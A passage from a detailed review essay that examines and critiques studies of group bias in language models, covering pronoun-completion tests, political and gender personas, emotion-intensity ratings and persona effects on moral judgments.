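People also use "we are" to introduce their business, apply for funding or welcome visitors to a website, so they have a reason to sound good. Some of the resulting sentences sound more like advertising than loyalty. One of the positive sentences in the study describes a group of talented young people on their way to the next level. When Hu and colleagues simply asked a chat model to finish "We are", it kept producing similar lines, such as "We are always ready to assist you."

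Sentiment is also only a rough guide to attitude. The classifier labeled one "We are" sentence negative because it apologized for an inconvenience. It would probably also label "They are starving" negative, though the writer might be sympathetic.

The two pronouns do lead to different topics, but after Hu and colleagues adjusted for topic, 44 of 51 models still showed solidarity and 37 still showed hostility. They also compared "As women, we are" with "As women, they are" in the smallest GPT-2, along with matching pairs for several other groups. The ratios were similar to those for the bare pronouns. Since both sentences are about women, a general preference for or against women can't explain the gap. But neither sentence mentions a rival group, and the second doesn't state the speaker's identity. The crossed design needs two named groups, each of which is "we" in one run and "they" in another.

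The association between "we" and pleasant words is real, but it may reflect language use more than favoritism toward a group. It isn't limited to English, since *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) found similar asymmetries in Chinese models. Several of those models also produced more toxic text after the feminine written form of "they" than after the default form.

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, looked for the association inside four openly available models, the newest being Llama-3 8B. They estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the gap between "we" and "they", then overwrote the signals on the most important ones. This shrank the gap more than overwriting random connections did, but it also made the models markedly worse at judging grammar, choosing sensible continuations and predicting ordinary text.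 If the models stored group loyalty separately, disabling it should do less damage to these abilities. Prama and colleagues say the pattern does not imply that a model has a social identity.

### What training adds and removes

Chat models, which have been through post-training, had lower odds ratios than models trained only to predict text. Most of the chat models' ratios were below 2, and GPT-4 showed essentially no gap, with ratios of 1.04 for solidarity and 1.00 for hostility.

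However, Hu and colleagues had to give most chat models a different prompt. GPT-4 typically responded to a bare "We are" by pointing out that the message seemed to have been cut off, so they gave a random sentence from the web first and then asked for a sentence starting with "We are" or "They are". The change of prompt alone could greatly affect the results. Gemma-7B-IT, a Google chat model that could handle both prompts, had a hostility ratio of 8.66 with the bare words and 1.27 with the longer prompt. With another Google model, the longer prompt increased solidarity from 0.96 to 1.54.

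A better comparison pairs open models with and without instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Most of these models were given only "We are" or "They are" to complete. Tuning reduced hostility but had no significant effect on solidarity. Post-training probably helps, but GPT-4's near-perfect score may be partly due to the prompt.

The effect of training text is much clearer. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned 12 small models, which means they trained them further, on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. The solidarity ratio rose from 1.86 to 4.61 and the hostility ratio from 1.83 to 6.50. After training on Republican tweets, GPT-2 wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." The models and prompts were the same before and after, so the tweets must have caused the change.

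This suggests filtering the text as a remedy. Hu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on the smallest GPT-2 after removing positive sentences about "we", negative sentences about "they", or both. Removing half of them made little difference. Removing all of one kind helped more, and removing all of both kinds lowered the scores to about their level before fine-tuning, or below it, and left almost no solidarity.

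But filtering worked here under easy conditions. Hu and colleagues filtered tweets for a short round of extra training on a very small model, which is easier than filtering the trillions of words used to train a large one. They also removed the kind of sentence that their test counts, so we can't tell from a low score whether the model would treat two groups more equally when it mattered. A filter like this also can't distinguish abuse from fair criticism, because an accurate sentence about something terrible a group has done will be negative too. The researchers acknowledge a tension between reducing bias and representing different viewpoints.

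Finally, they searched two public collections of real chatbot conversations for the same wording and found 25,395 sentences. The odds ratios were 1.80 for solidarity and 1.57 for hostility in the models' sentences, and 1.86 and 2.58 in the users' own sentences, so users showed more hostility than the models. This confirms that the pattern also occurs in real conversations, but "we" is even harder to interpret there. For example, if a user asks ChatGPT to announce a new product, the "we" in the answer is the user's company.

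### Personas built from values

Two studies led by Wenchao Dong at KAIST, a South Korean university, replaced the pronoun with a persona. *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024) used cultural identities. ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), Gemini and Llama 2 rated their agreement, from 1 to 9, with 8 statements that favor individualism and 9 that favor collectivism. One individualist statement was that people should live independently of others. The models rated each statement 100 times without a persona and 100 times with one.

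The persona was someone who gives "extremely more importance" to individualism in English, French and German, and to collectivism in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Dong and colleagues defined in-group bias as the rise in agreement with the persona's own values, and out-group bias as the fall in agreement with the other values.

Agreement with the other values fell much more than agreement with the persona's own values rose. For ChatGPT, the average fall was 3.96 points and the average rise was 1.15, a ratio of 3.45. The ratio was 5.18 for Gemini and 1.84 for Llama 2. Dong and colleagues concluded that negativity toward the out-group exceeded favor toward the in-group, and they considered the negativity more worrying because it leads to prejudice and discrimination. That imbalance would make models rather unlike people, whose favoritism in cooperation comes mostly from generosity to their own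 group.

But the scale itself makes this result more likely. Without a persona, ChatGPT already agreed with nearly every statement. In English, it gave the individualist statements an average of 7.00 and the collectivist ones 7.37. On a scale that ends at 9, agreement with individualism could rise by at most 2 points and rose by 1.49, or about 75% of the available room. Agreement with collectivism could fall by 6.37 points and fell by 3.96, or 62% of the room. By this measure, the in-group change was larger in four of the six languages. The conclusion is not secure because it depends on which measure is used, and available room is not obviously the right one either.

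The design has other weaknesses. Dong and colleagues never tried a collectivist persona in English or an individualist one in Chinese, so they can't fully separate the effect of the persona from that of the language. The persona also nearly determines the answers, because someone who cares far more about individualism than collectivism should rate collectivist statements lower. When they removed the word "Individualism" or "Collectivism" and left only the description of the values, ChatGPT's average fall was still 2.52 points, which suggests the model was following a description of beliefs, with or without a group label. The test also includes no people from either group for the model to favor.

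### Giving GPT-4o a party and a gender

*Persona Setting Pitfall* (Dong, Chin and colleagues, 2024) used real groups and came closer to a crossed design. GPT-4o rated six statements that express Republican values and six that express Democratic ones, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), again 100 times each. It rated them with no persona, with a Republican persona, and with a Democratic persona.

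| | Agreement with Republican statements | Agreement with Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | −1.53 | 2.43 |
| Republican persona | 0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democratic persona | −2.54 | 2.84 |

With no persona (top row), GPT-4o's agreement with the Democratic statements was 3.96 points higher than with the Republican ones. It still favored the Democratic statements when told it was a "human" or a political independent.

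The Republican persona raised agreement with Republican statements by 2.43 points and lowered agreement with Democratic ones by 2.97. The Democratic persona raised agreement with its own side by only 0.41 and lowered agreement with the other by about 1. Dong and colleagues interpret this as out-group bias at least as strong as in-group bias. But agreement with the Democratic statements again had little room to rise, since it started at 2.43 and couldn't go above 3. As shares of the available room, each persona's two changes are nearly identical, at 54% and 55% for the Republican and 72% and 69% for the Democrat. So the data fit a simpler account in which the persona moves all the answers toward one party and away from the other, with no special hostility.

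The crossed formula from the first section gives a clearer summary. The Republican persona preferred its own side's statements by 1.44 points, and the Democratic persona preferred its own by 5.38. The average, 3.41, is the effect of the match between persona and statement. Half the difference, 1.97, implies a general preference for Democratic statements under either persona. The match effect is large, but it concerns stated opinions, and a Republican persona would be expected to agree with Republicans.

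Dong and colleagues also recommend giving the model the disfavored group's persona to reduce bias. The Republican persona cut the gap between the two sets of statements from 3.96 to 1.44, whereas an instruction not to discriminate on political grounds cut it only to 3.00, and a reminder to avoid bias only to 3.78. However, these figures ignore the gap's direction, which the persona reversed from favoring the Democratic statements to favoring the Republican ones.

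*I Am Not Them* includes a similar test on the older ChatGPT, where the gap shrank from 3.67 to 0.17 under a Republican persona. The small gap came from extreme answers canceling out, not from neutral answers to individual questions. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 2.92 for the conservative statements. The maximum on this scale is about 3, which requires half the answers at each end, so the model was strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing nearly every time.

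The gender experiment in *Persona Setting Pitfall* is in some ways more informative, because the instruction was only "Suppose you are a man" or "Suppose you are a woman", with no beliefs attached. GPT-4o rated five hostile statements about men and five about women. On average, it rejected nearly all of them, but without a persona it rejected those about women more firmly (−2.58) than those about men (−1.06). When told it was a man, it rejected hostility toward men more firmly than it had without a persona (−1.80) and hostility toward women less firmly (−2.08). When told it was a woman, it rejected hostility toward men less firmly than it had without a persona (−0.54) and hostility toward women slightly less firmly (−2.43).

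With these numbers, the crossed formula gives an in-group effect of about 0.8 points and a general preference for women of about 1.1 points. Even with a male persona, GPT-4o objected slightly more to insults against women than against men. The in-group effect is much smaller than the match effect for parties, but it is harder to dismiss because the persona didn't specify what to think.

### Five newer models and two kinds of partisan

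By the end of 2025, researchers had combined "We are" and "They are" sentences with assigned personas. In *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) had five models (Llama-3.1, Grok-3.0, GPT-4.1, Gemma-2.0 and DeepSeek-3.1) write these sentences, first without a political identity and then as a US conservative or liberal. GPT-4.1 scored each sentence from 0 (no bias) to 100 (extreme favoritism toward "us" or hostility toward "them").

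Both political personas raised the scores overall. For example, GPT-4.1's average for "They are" sentences was 45 without a political identity, 69 as a liberal and 87 as a conservative. The conservative personas were consistently more hostile than the liberal ones, although the difference varied considerably.

| Hostility score for "They are" sentences | Conservative | Liberal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.2 | 68.6 |
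| Grok-3.0 | 82.3 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 76.8 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1 | 94.7 | 91.4 |

Liberal personas generally had solidarity scores equal to or higher than those of conservative personas in their "We are" sentences. With Llama-3.1, the averages were 92.2 for the liberal persona and 76.3 for the conservative one. Prama and colleagues suggest that models have learned to link each identity with an outlook as well as a set of opinions.

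That may be right, but part of the difference probably comes from the word "they". Many of the liberal persona's typical "They are" sentences praise people who campaign for social justice or the environment, who are the persona's allies rather than an out-group. The typical conservative sentences accuse someone of promoting socialism. Prama and colleagues also ran a version in which the prompt named the opposing side as the target. Hostility rose by 9.1% for liberal personas and 7.7% for conservative ones. Even in this better test, the conservative personas remained about 10% more hostile overall.

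The scoring raises doubts too. In the published examples, a conservative sentence about a socialist agenda leading to economic collapse received 100, while a liberal sentence describing opponents as fundamentally against equality, justice and human rights received 80. It's hard to see why the first is more hostile. GPT-4.1's scores differed from human ratings by 12.6 points on average. Random errors would cancel out over thousands of sentences, but the errors would not cancel out if GPT-4.1 systematically scores liberal sentences too low. Very different sentences can also get the same score. A conservative sentence about protecting the Constitution received the maximum of 100, as did a sentence in the published examples calling for "them" to be eliminated.

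Prama and colleagues also tested OLMoE, a small open model, and found much lower scores of 20 for "We are" and 13 for "They are" when it had no political identity. They attribute the lower scores to its training text, which they describe as free of social media. That explanation fits the filtering results of Hu and colleagues, but OLMoE also differs from the other models in size and design, and we can't tell from one model which difference mattered.

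For their own remedy, which comes later in the process, they trained three older models to prefer neutral judgments of partisan sentences over biased ones. For Llama 2 without a political identity, the score for "They are" sentences dropped from 75 to 18, and with the conservative persona it dropped from 96 to 36. Giving the model a few examples in the prompt achieved far less. But the training also made the conservative and liberal personas more alike, which could be a drawback for anyone who wants to simulate partisans realistically.

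### Portrayal or partial conduct?

If a user tells a model to be a Republican, the model may just be imitating one well. For example, the GPT-4o test included the statement that mothers may have careers but are homemakers first. A Republican persona that agrees with this may be portraying Republicans well or badly, but it hasn't treated anybody better or worse. Hostile sentences written on request may likewise be imitation, as when a novelist writes a bigoted character.

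The objection also applies to the pronoun experiments. A model that has only learned to predict text will continue "We are" as the person who wrote those words probably would. Prama and colleagues concede much of this. They call a model biased when its text would suggest bias if a person had written it, and they leave open whether the model has anything else that goes with bias in people.

A researcher could test some of this by asking the model, with no persona, to predict how a Republican would answer each question. If the predictions match the persona's answers, those answers reflect only what the model knows about Republicans. Comparing them with the answers of real Republicans would then show whether that knowledge is accurate. Dong and colleagues measured how far a persona moved the model from its default, which can't distinguish an accurate portrait from a caricature.

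To act with partiality, a model must make a decision that affects somebody. Suppose a model with a party persona grades two equally good essays, one by a Republican student and one by a Democrat. If the grades favor the persona's party, and the advantage switches when the persona's party does, one student is worse off because of a group label. This is closer to what people usually mean by favoritism than agreeing with a list of statements is.

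Even then, someone could reply that real partisans grade unfairly, so a good impression would include unfair grades. The researcher could respond by adding to the prompt that the grades are for real students and must not depend on party. The impression is fairly harmless if the gap in grades then disappears. If the gap remains, the model is failing at its task, and the student is graded unfairly even if the model is in character.

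Another option is to use groups that nobody has written about. A model's training data includes a great deal about Republicans, but nothing to suggest that members of "Group K" are hostile to "Group T", so favoritism between them can't be an accurate portrayal of those particular groups. It could still come from a general script about how groups behave, and the same doubt applies to the boys in Tajfel's experiments.

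Until someone runs such tests, the persona results up to 2025 are best read as evidence that an identity changes what a model says. The same caution applies when a model with a persona predicts other people's emotions or fills in a moral questionnaire, because it can do both by imitation.

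## 2025: do models predict weaker feelings in outsiders?

In March 2025, Hou and colleagues published an experiment that crossed personas with targets on a much larger scale than the party and gender tests on GPT-4o. The model takes on a persona, reads about something that happened to a person from a named group, and rates how strongly that person felt an emotion. If models reproduce the empathy gap found in people, they should give higher ratings when the persona and that person share a group.

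### The task

The stories come from crowd-enVENT, a collection of events that people recalled when asked about a particular emotion. For example, one person recalled being sad after dozens of job rejections. Hou and colleagues used 6,050 events covering 12 emotions, including sadness, anger, shame, joy, pride and boredom.

The system prompt sets the persona, for example "You are a Black person", and asks for a rating from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). The next message says that an Asian person, for example, is describing a situation in which they felt sad, then gives the story and asks how much sadness the person felt. The study calls the persona the "perceiver" and the person in the story the "experiencer". Both identities are assigned regardless of who actually wrote the story, and the story stays the same when they change.

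The labels cover three categories:

- four racial or ethnic groups from the US census (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic), under 18 names such as "a Caucasian" and "an African American"
- 21 nationalities, in the form "a person from Japan"
- five religions (Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Buddhist and Hindu)

Within each category, every persona rated every target. The personas and targets both included an unspecified "a person", which makes 36 pairs for religion, 361 for race and 484 for nationality.

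The four models were Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B from Meta, Mistral-7B, and Qwen-2-7B from Alibaba. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. All four are openly available and more than two years old.

Each model went through the procedure seven times, once with the default prompt and once with each of six variations. Three variations made the persona instruction more insistent, for example by ordering the model to answer in "strict accordance" with the identity. One shortened the scale to 0–10. The last two rewrote the story, one as a full first-person sentence that names the emotion and the other in the third person. In total, each model gave about 37 million ratings.

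### From ratings to a gap score

For each pair, Hou and colleagues averaged the ratings over all events and put the average in one cell of a matrix. They standardized the matrix by subtracting its mean from each cell and dividing by its standard deviation. The gap score is the mean of the same-group cells minus the mean of the different-group cells, leaving out "a person".

Here are invented averages for two models, with two religions each:

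| | Model 1, Christian target | Model 1, Hindu target | Model 2, Christian target | Model 2, Hindu target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian persona | 64 | 48 | 81.4 | 79.8 |
| Hindu persona | 36 | 52 | 78.6 | 80.2 |

Model 1's cells have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the standardized values are 1.4 and −0.2 in the top row and −1.4 and 0.2 in the bottom row. The same-group cells average 0.8 and the others −0.8, which gives a gap score of 1.6.

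Model 2's cells have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 1. Its standardized values are the same as model 1's, so its gap score is also 1.6. But model 1 rates its own group 16 points higher, and model 2 only 1.6 points higher. The score describes how much the match between persona and target stands out from the other variation in the matrix. To get the gap in points, we multiply the score by the standard deviation.

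### One large gap and several small ones

The appendix to the paper gives the standard deviations, so the conversion is possible for all four models. These are the scores with the default prompt, with the approximate gap in points in brackets:

| | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73 (27) | 2.40 (29) | 1.97 (37) |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.16 (5.2) | 1.09 (1.5) | 1.26 (3.1) |
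| Mistral-7B | 0.58 (0.7) | 0.72 (0.5) | 0.46 (0.4) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 (0.8) | 0.33 (0.3) | −0.19 (−0.2) |

Llama-8B's gaps are very large. For race, its score is three times Mistral's, but its gap in points is about 40 times as large. In this table, the gaps for Mistral and Llama-70B are all under one point out of 100, which would hardly matter to anyone using the ratings.

Hou and colleagues conclude that models tend to predict stronger emotions for in-group members, and they are right about the direction. Across the four models, three categories and seven prompts, 77 of the 84 scores are positive. To see which scores could be chance, they shuffled the personas and the targets 10,000 times and recalculated the score each time. With the default prompt, only the religion scores of Mistral and Llama-70B fall within the range that covers 95% of the shuffled results. When averaged over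 thousands of events, even a gap of a third of a point can be statistically clear. Under three of the other prompts, Llama-70B favored the out-group on religion by more than chance would explain.

The scores are also hard to compare between categories, because the highest possible score depends on the share of cells that are same-group cells. If this share is *p*, the maximum is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which a model reaches when all the same-group cells have one value and all the other cells have another. Counting only named groups, *p* is 27% for race, 5% for nationality and 20% for religion, so the maximums are about 2.3, 4.7 and 2.5. Llama-8B's highest score, 2.40 for nationality, is about half of the maximum, while its 1.73 for race is about three-quarters.

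The conversion to points is approximate and shouldn't be extended to the insistent personas. Under one of them, Llama-8B's nationality score is 3.78, exactly the difference between the lowest and highest cells in the published matrix. A difference between two averages could only be that large if every same-group cell had the highest value and every other cell the lowest. It seems more likely that the score and the published range come from slightly different sets of cells.

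### Why Llama-3.1-8B stands out

Model size alone doesn't explain the result. Llama-70B is much larger than Llama-8B and has almost no gap, but Mistral and Qwen are about as small as Llama-8B and also have far smaller gaps.

Llama-8B also gave much lower ratings overall. Its averages for the three categories were between 42 and 49, compared with 71 to 80 for the other models on the same stories. It gave higher ratings when the persona or the target was just "a person", so naming a group seems to have lowered its ratings, especially when the two groups differed.

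One possible explanation is that the model sometimes mixed up the two roles. It had been told that it was a Hindu, then read a story in which a Christian says "I", and it may have answered 0 because the story wasn't about a Hindu. Misunderstanding the question in this way would still look like a large empathy gap. An average of 45 could come from thousands of ratings near 45 or from a mixture of zeros and 80s, so we would need the individual ratings, not just the published averages, to tell whether this happened.

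The wording of the story affects the size of the gap. Llama-8B's gap for race fell from about 27 points to 16 with full first-person sentences, and to 13 with third-person stories. The scores fell proportionally much less (from 1.73 to 1.41 and 1.62, respectively), because the standard deviation fell too.

Refusals are another problem, because Hou and colleagues excluded events that a model declined to rate. This hardly affects the default prompt, but under two of the insistent personas Llama-8B's refusal rates for race were 43% and 54%. Many of the refusals involved particular pairs, such as a Caucasian persona with a Black target. The higher race scores under those prompts (2.18 and 2.09) therefore come from a non-random subset of the events.

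### Which groups and countries got lower ratings

The closer analysis of individual groups covers only Llama-8B. White personas gave the highest ratings and Black personas the lowest. Among targets, Asian people received the lowest ratings and Hispanic people the highest, with "a Latina" at the top.

Hou and colleagues write in their introduction that Llama-8B's intensity ratings were lower overall for minority groups. That fits the results for Asian targets and Black personas, but not for Hispanic targets. They wonder whether the high ratings for "a Latina" reflect a stereotype of women as overly emotional, in which case the ratings would not be a sign of favor.

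These differences don't depend on a match between persona and target, so they aren't in-group effects. The gap score removes them for nationality and religion, where each group has one name. It doesn't fully remove them for race, because six of the 18 names are Hispanic and three are Asian. Hispanic people are the targets in 42% of the same-group cells but 30% of the others, so a general bonus of 10 points for Hispanic targets would add about 1.2 points to the apparent in-group gap. That is small compared with a gap of 27 points, but it would matter for a model with a gap of less than one point.

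The lowest rating for any pair of nationalities was about 11 out of 100, given by a Palestinian persona to a person from Israel. The average was 44. A Ukrainian persona also gave low ratings to a person from Russia. Hou and colleagues suggest that the model is reflecting the history of these conflicts. The Palestinian persona gave low ratings overall, which explains part of the Israeli result. The rest may be the model's portrayal, fair or not, of how a Palestinian would answer. In Llama-70B, the lowest rating for any pair of nationalities was about 75, compared with an average of 79.

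National stereotypes about emotion could also affect the ratings. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) gave four models 110 nationality personas and asked what they would feel in various situations. The models named shame more often for personas from Asia-Pacific countries, and fear and joy more often for African ones. A stereotype that one nationality feels things more strongly would raise a whole row or column of the matrix, so it can't explain an advantage that appears only when persona and target match.

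### Does the rating measure empathy?

Hou and colleagues call their task a proxy for empathy. They borrowed it from research on "intensity bias", people's tendency to see weaker emotions in members of other ethnic groups. The link to empathy is plausible in people, because someone who underestimates another person's suffering has less reason to help.

Researchers don't agree on what to call this ability. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects cognitive empathy with working out what others think and feel, and affective empathy with emotional intelligence. By that definition, rating someone's sadness is a cognitive task. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025), Malik, Karnaze and colleagues instead count recognizing an emotion as affective empathy and writing a suitable reply as cognitive empathy. In *The Practical Impacts of Theoretical Constructs on Empathy Modeling* (2025),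 Lahnala, Welch and colleagues think it is unclear how the many definitions in language research relate to one another.

The more serious problem is that a higher rating isn't always kinder. Rating a rejected applicant's sadness at 80 instead of 60 looks sympathetic, but doing the same for a Black man's anger could reflect a stereotype. The gap score pools all 12 emotions. If the gap were as large for boredom as for sadness, it would be strange to call it compassion. Separate scores for each emotion would help. So would comparing the ratings with how strongly the writers said they had felt, because a lower rating is sometimes more accurate.

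A rating also may not predict how a model talks to someone who is upset. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave personas to three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and had them reply to people seeking support online. Software scored each reply from 0 to 2 on emotional acknowledgment, understanding of the situation, and questions that invite the person to say more. Compared with "a person", Llama-8B's Black persona scored 0.11 lower on acknowledgment but 0.48 higher on understanding. So the persona that gave the lowest ratings in the intensity task did not write less empathetic replies on every measure. The other two models did not show this pattern, and the experiment can't show an in-group effect because the people seeking support had no stated group.

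### Evidence from other models

Nobody appears to have repeated the intensity task on newer models, so its most striking result still depends on one small model from 2024. Several later studies test parts of the same question.

Malik and colleagues varied the user's culture, age and gender but did not assign the model a group. Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to guess a hidden emotion word in a user's story and, separately, write a reply. The models predicted the weakest emotions and wrote the least empathetic replies for users from "Confucian" cultures, a category that includes China and Japan. This resembles Llama-8B's low ratings for Asian targets, which were also a general difference between groups. The models guessed the hidden word correctly only 12% to 18% of the time, although they could answer with any word.

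Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) used the closest later design in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*. They gave six models personas from 15 countries. Each persona read 350 real events from each of those countries and chose which of seven emotions it would feel. GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 74% when the persona and the writer came from the same country, the same as its average across all pairings. The writer's country mattered more than the persona's, and events from China were the hardest for GPT-4o. Its Chinese persona did somewhat better on those events, at 67% compared with an average of 62%.

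This result is only weak evidence against an in-group effect, because the prompt didn't include the writer's country of origin. The model could identify the writer as the persona's compatriot only from the story. The experiment therefore tests whether a national persona brings useful cultural knowledge, and provides little evidence about what happens when the model sees a group label.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, did use labels. In November 2026 they had 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rate patients' pain from 0 to 10. They changed only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or implied with a name. On 50 cases written by a clinician, no group's average differed from that of white men by more than 0.17 points. The few differences that stayed statistically significant after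 correction for multiple tests within a model were all higher pain ratings or more offers of opioids for Black patients.

These models had no persona, so the study can't rule out an in-group effect. It is evidence against the idea that models generally predict less suffering in minority groups, at least when the text is detailed. The 50 cases describe injuries and symptoms in detail, and these clinical details accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in each model's ratings. A group label could affect the ratings much more in a one-line story about a job rejection.

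## 2025 and 2026: do personas change moral judgment?

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 gave models a persona and asked for moral judgments about what someone ought to do, rather than ratings of how sad somebody feels. They found that the persona affected the judgments. A persona might change how much weight the model gives to a value such as loyalty, or it might lead the model to side with the persona's own group. The first can happen without the second, since a football fan who cares a great deal about loyalty may also admire it in a rival club's fans. Testing for favoritism therefore requires asking the model to judge people inside and outside the persona's group.

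### Loyalty as a value

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave 15 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much people care about fairness, loyalty to a group, respect for authority, purity, and preventing harm. It has 30 questions, each answered from 0 to 5. The models answered every question 10 times under each of 100 personas, including a Slovenian industrial designer and a retired historian interested in Texan habitat law.

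With no persona, the models' average loyalty score was 2.53. It rose to 4.74 for a member of ultrAslan, the hardcore fan group of the Turkish football club Galatasaray, and fell to 1.63 for a skeptical statistician. For a traditionalist who believes people should celebrate Christmas only in December, loyalty rose to 3.96 and authority rose from 2.55 to 4.58. That persona's description doesn't mention authority, so the models seem to have inferred a whole outlook from one opinion about when to celebrate Christmas.

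Costa and colleagues summarize the answers with two measures. *Moral susceptibility* is how much a model's answers differ between personas. For each question, they average the model's answers under each persona and take the standard deviation of those averages. They then average these standard deviations over the 30 questions. *Moral robustness* is how consistently a model answers when it plays the same persona repeatedly. They take the standard deviation of its repeated answers to each question, average this over all personas and questions, and divide 1 by the result.

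If a model always answers 4 as one persona and 2 as another, its susceptibility on that question is 1 and its robustness is infinite, because repeating the question never changes the answer. If it instead alternates between 3 and 5 as the first persona and between 1 and 3 as the second, its averages are still 4 and 2. Its susceptibility is therefore still 1, but its robustness falls to 1.

The third column below converts robustness back into points on the questionnaire's scale.

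| Model family | Robustness | Average variation on repetition, in points | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (2 models) | 92–108 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini (2) | 10–28 | 0.04–0.10 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT (5) | 10–14 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama (2) | 4.4–4.6 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek (2) | 3.3–4.1 | 0.25–0.31 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok (2) | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77–0.92 |

The Claude models give almost the same answer each time they play a given persona, but changing the persona shifts their answers about as much as it does for other models. The name "robustness" is therefore slightly misleading, because it suggests that they resist personas. The highest robustness is about 33 times the lowest, but even the least consistent models vary by only about 0.3 points. Costa and colleagues ran the main test with very little randomness in the models' output, and when they tested some models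 with more, robustness fell quickly.

A model's family accounts for 96% of the variation in robustness (measured on a logarithmic scale), so Costa and colleagues think that post-training mostly determines robustness. They attribute susceptibility to pre-training because they found no clear difference between families. I trust the second conclusion less, because family still accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, and 15 models are too few to tell whether that was chance. Comparing the same models before and after post-training would be a direct test.

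Personas also affect how models judge everyday disputes. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 131 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Human judges had disagreed on the chosen stories, with an average verdict exactly in the middle. Four models scored the blame from 1 (the narrator is clearly at fault) to 5 (the other party is), using 500 personas that each combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality.

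Ideology and personality changed the scores most, while social class had no significant effect. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least, and authoritarian-right personas most. Conservative personas gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal ones to care and fairness. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. When Liu and colleagues had disagreeing personas argue for up to five rounds, the authoritarian ones reached agreement less often.

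The third design uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 of these dilemmas for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They used seven pairs of opposite personas, such as "You are a conservative person" and "You are a progressive person", and calculated nine preferences for each persona, including sparing the young over the old and more people over fewer. Each preference ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the model favors neither side.

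Kim and colleagues measured the distance between two personas by squaring their difference on each of nine preferences, adding the squares and taking the square root. GPT-4o's political personas were 0.48 apart, and the other pairs were much closer together. The model tended to spare people of higher social status as a conservative and people of lower status as a progressive.

Real conservatives and progressives differed very little in the Moral Machine, so an accurate imitation of either would hardly have changed GPT-4o's choices. By the same measure of distance, GPT-4o was 1.16 away from real progressives when given a progressive persona, but only 0.85 away from its human baseline without a persona. This is good evidence that the progressive persona was a caricature, at least on these questions. The results for Llama 2 are much less useful, because it gave a clear answer less than 10% of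 the time with a conservative or very religious persona.

### Does the persona side with its own group?

These results do not show that a persona favors people like itself. The Galatasaray fan in the questionnaire never has to choose between a fellow fan and a supporter of another club. Liu and colleagues gave a Nigerian persona and a French one the same Reddit stories, and did not vary the nationality, class or politics of the people in them.

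The Moral Machine choices do vary the people at risk, and some set women against men. The personas include a woman and a man, so the data contain the crossed design from the first section. Kim and colleagues do not report an in-group effect, but we can calculate one from their measures. Let *w* be the preference for sparing women under the female persona, and *m* the same preference under the male persona. The female persona favors its own gender by *w* and the male persona by −*m*, so the in-group effect is the average of the two, (*w* − *m*)/2.

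We can put a rough upper limit on the in-group effect for GPT-4o. The distance between the male and female personas includes the difference between *w* and *m*, so that difference can't be larger than the distance. The distance was smaller than the 0.48 between the political personas, which means the in-group effect was below 0.24. This limit is too high to tell us much, since an effect of 0.2 would be a serious bias in a self-driving car.

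GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 moved toward sparing men over women under personas in general, not just the male one, so the change was in general group preference. Age is harder to use than gender because Kim and colleagues' "older" personas could be as young as 32, a poor match for elderly pedestrians.

Liu and colleagues came close to testing partiality in another way. They told the model to imagine being the narrator or the person on the other side of a dispute, rather than judging it from outside. A score above 3 means the model blamed the other person more than the narrator, and a score below 3 means the reverse.

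| The model's viewpoint | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| The other person | 1.82 | 2.28 |

Switching which party the model played moved the score by about 1.5 points in both models, always in that party's favor. The stories were the same, so the partiality follows the assigned identity. But this is partiality toward oneself, and telling a model to imagine being one of the parties comes close to telling it to favor that party. A test of group loyalty would keep the model outside the dispute, give it a religion, and swap the religions of the narrator and the other person. Hou and colleagues made that kind of swap for emotions, but none of these studies made it for blame.

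### What is right, what people do, and what the model would do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) varies a personal relationship instead of a persona. Someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crime is an assault, a burglary or a fraud, at one of four levels of severity. The frauds range from adding $20 to a travel expense to adding $20,000 to a department's travel budget with fabricated vendor slips.

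Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered one of three questions about each case: is it right to report it, do you report it, or do people report it? On average, they answered yes to each of the first two questions more than 90% of the time, but they predicted that people would report only about half the time.

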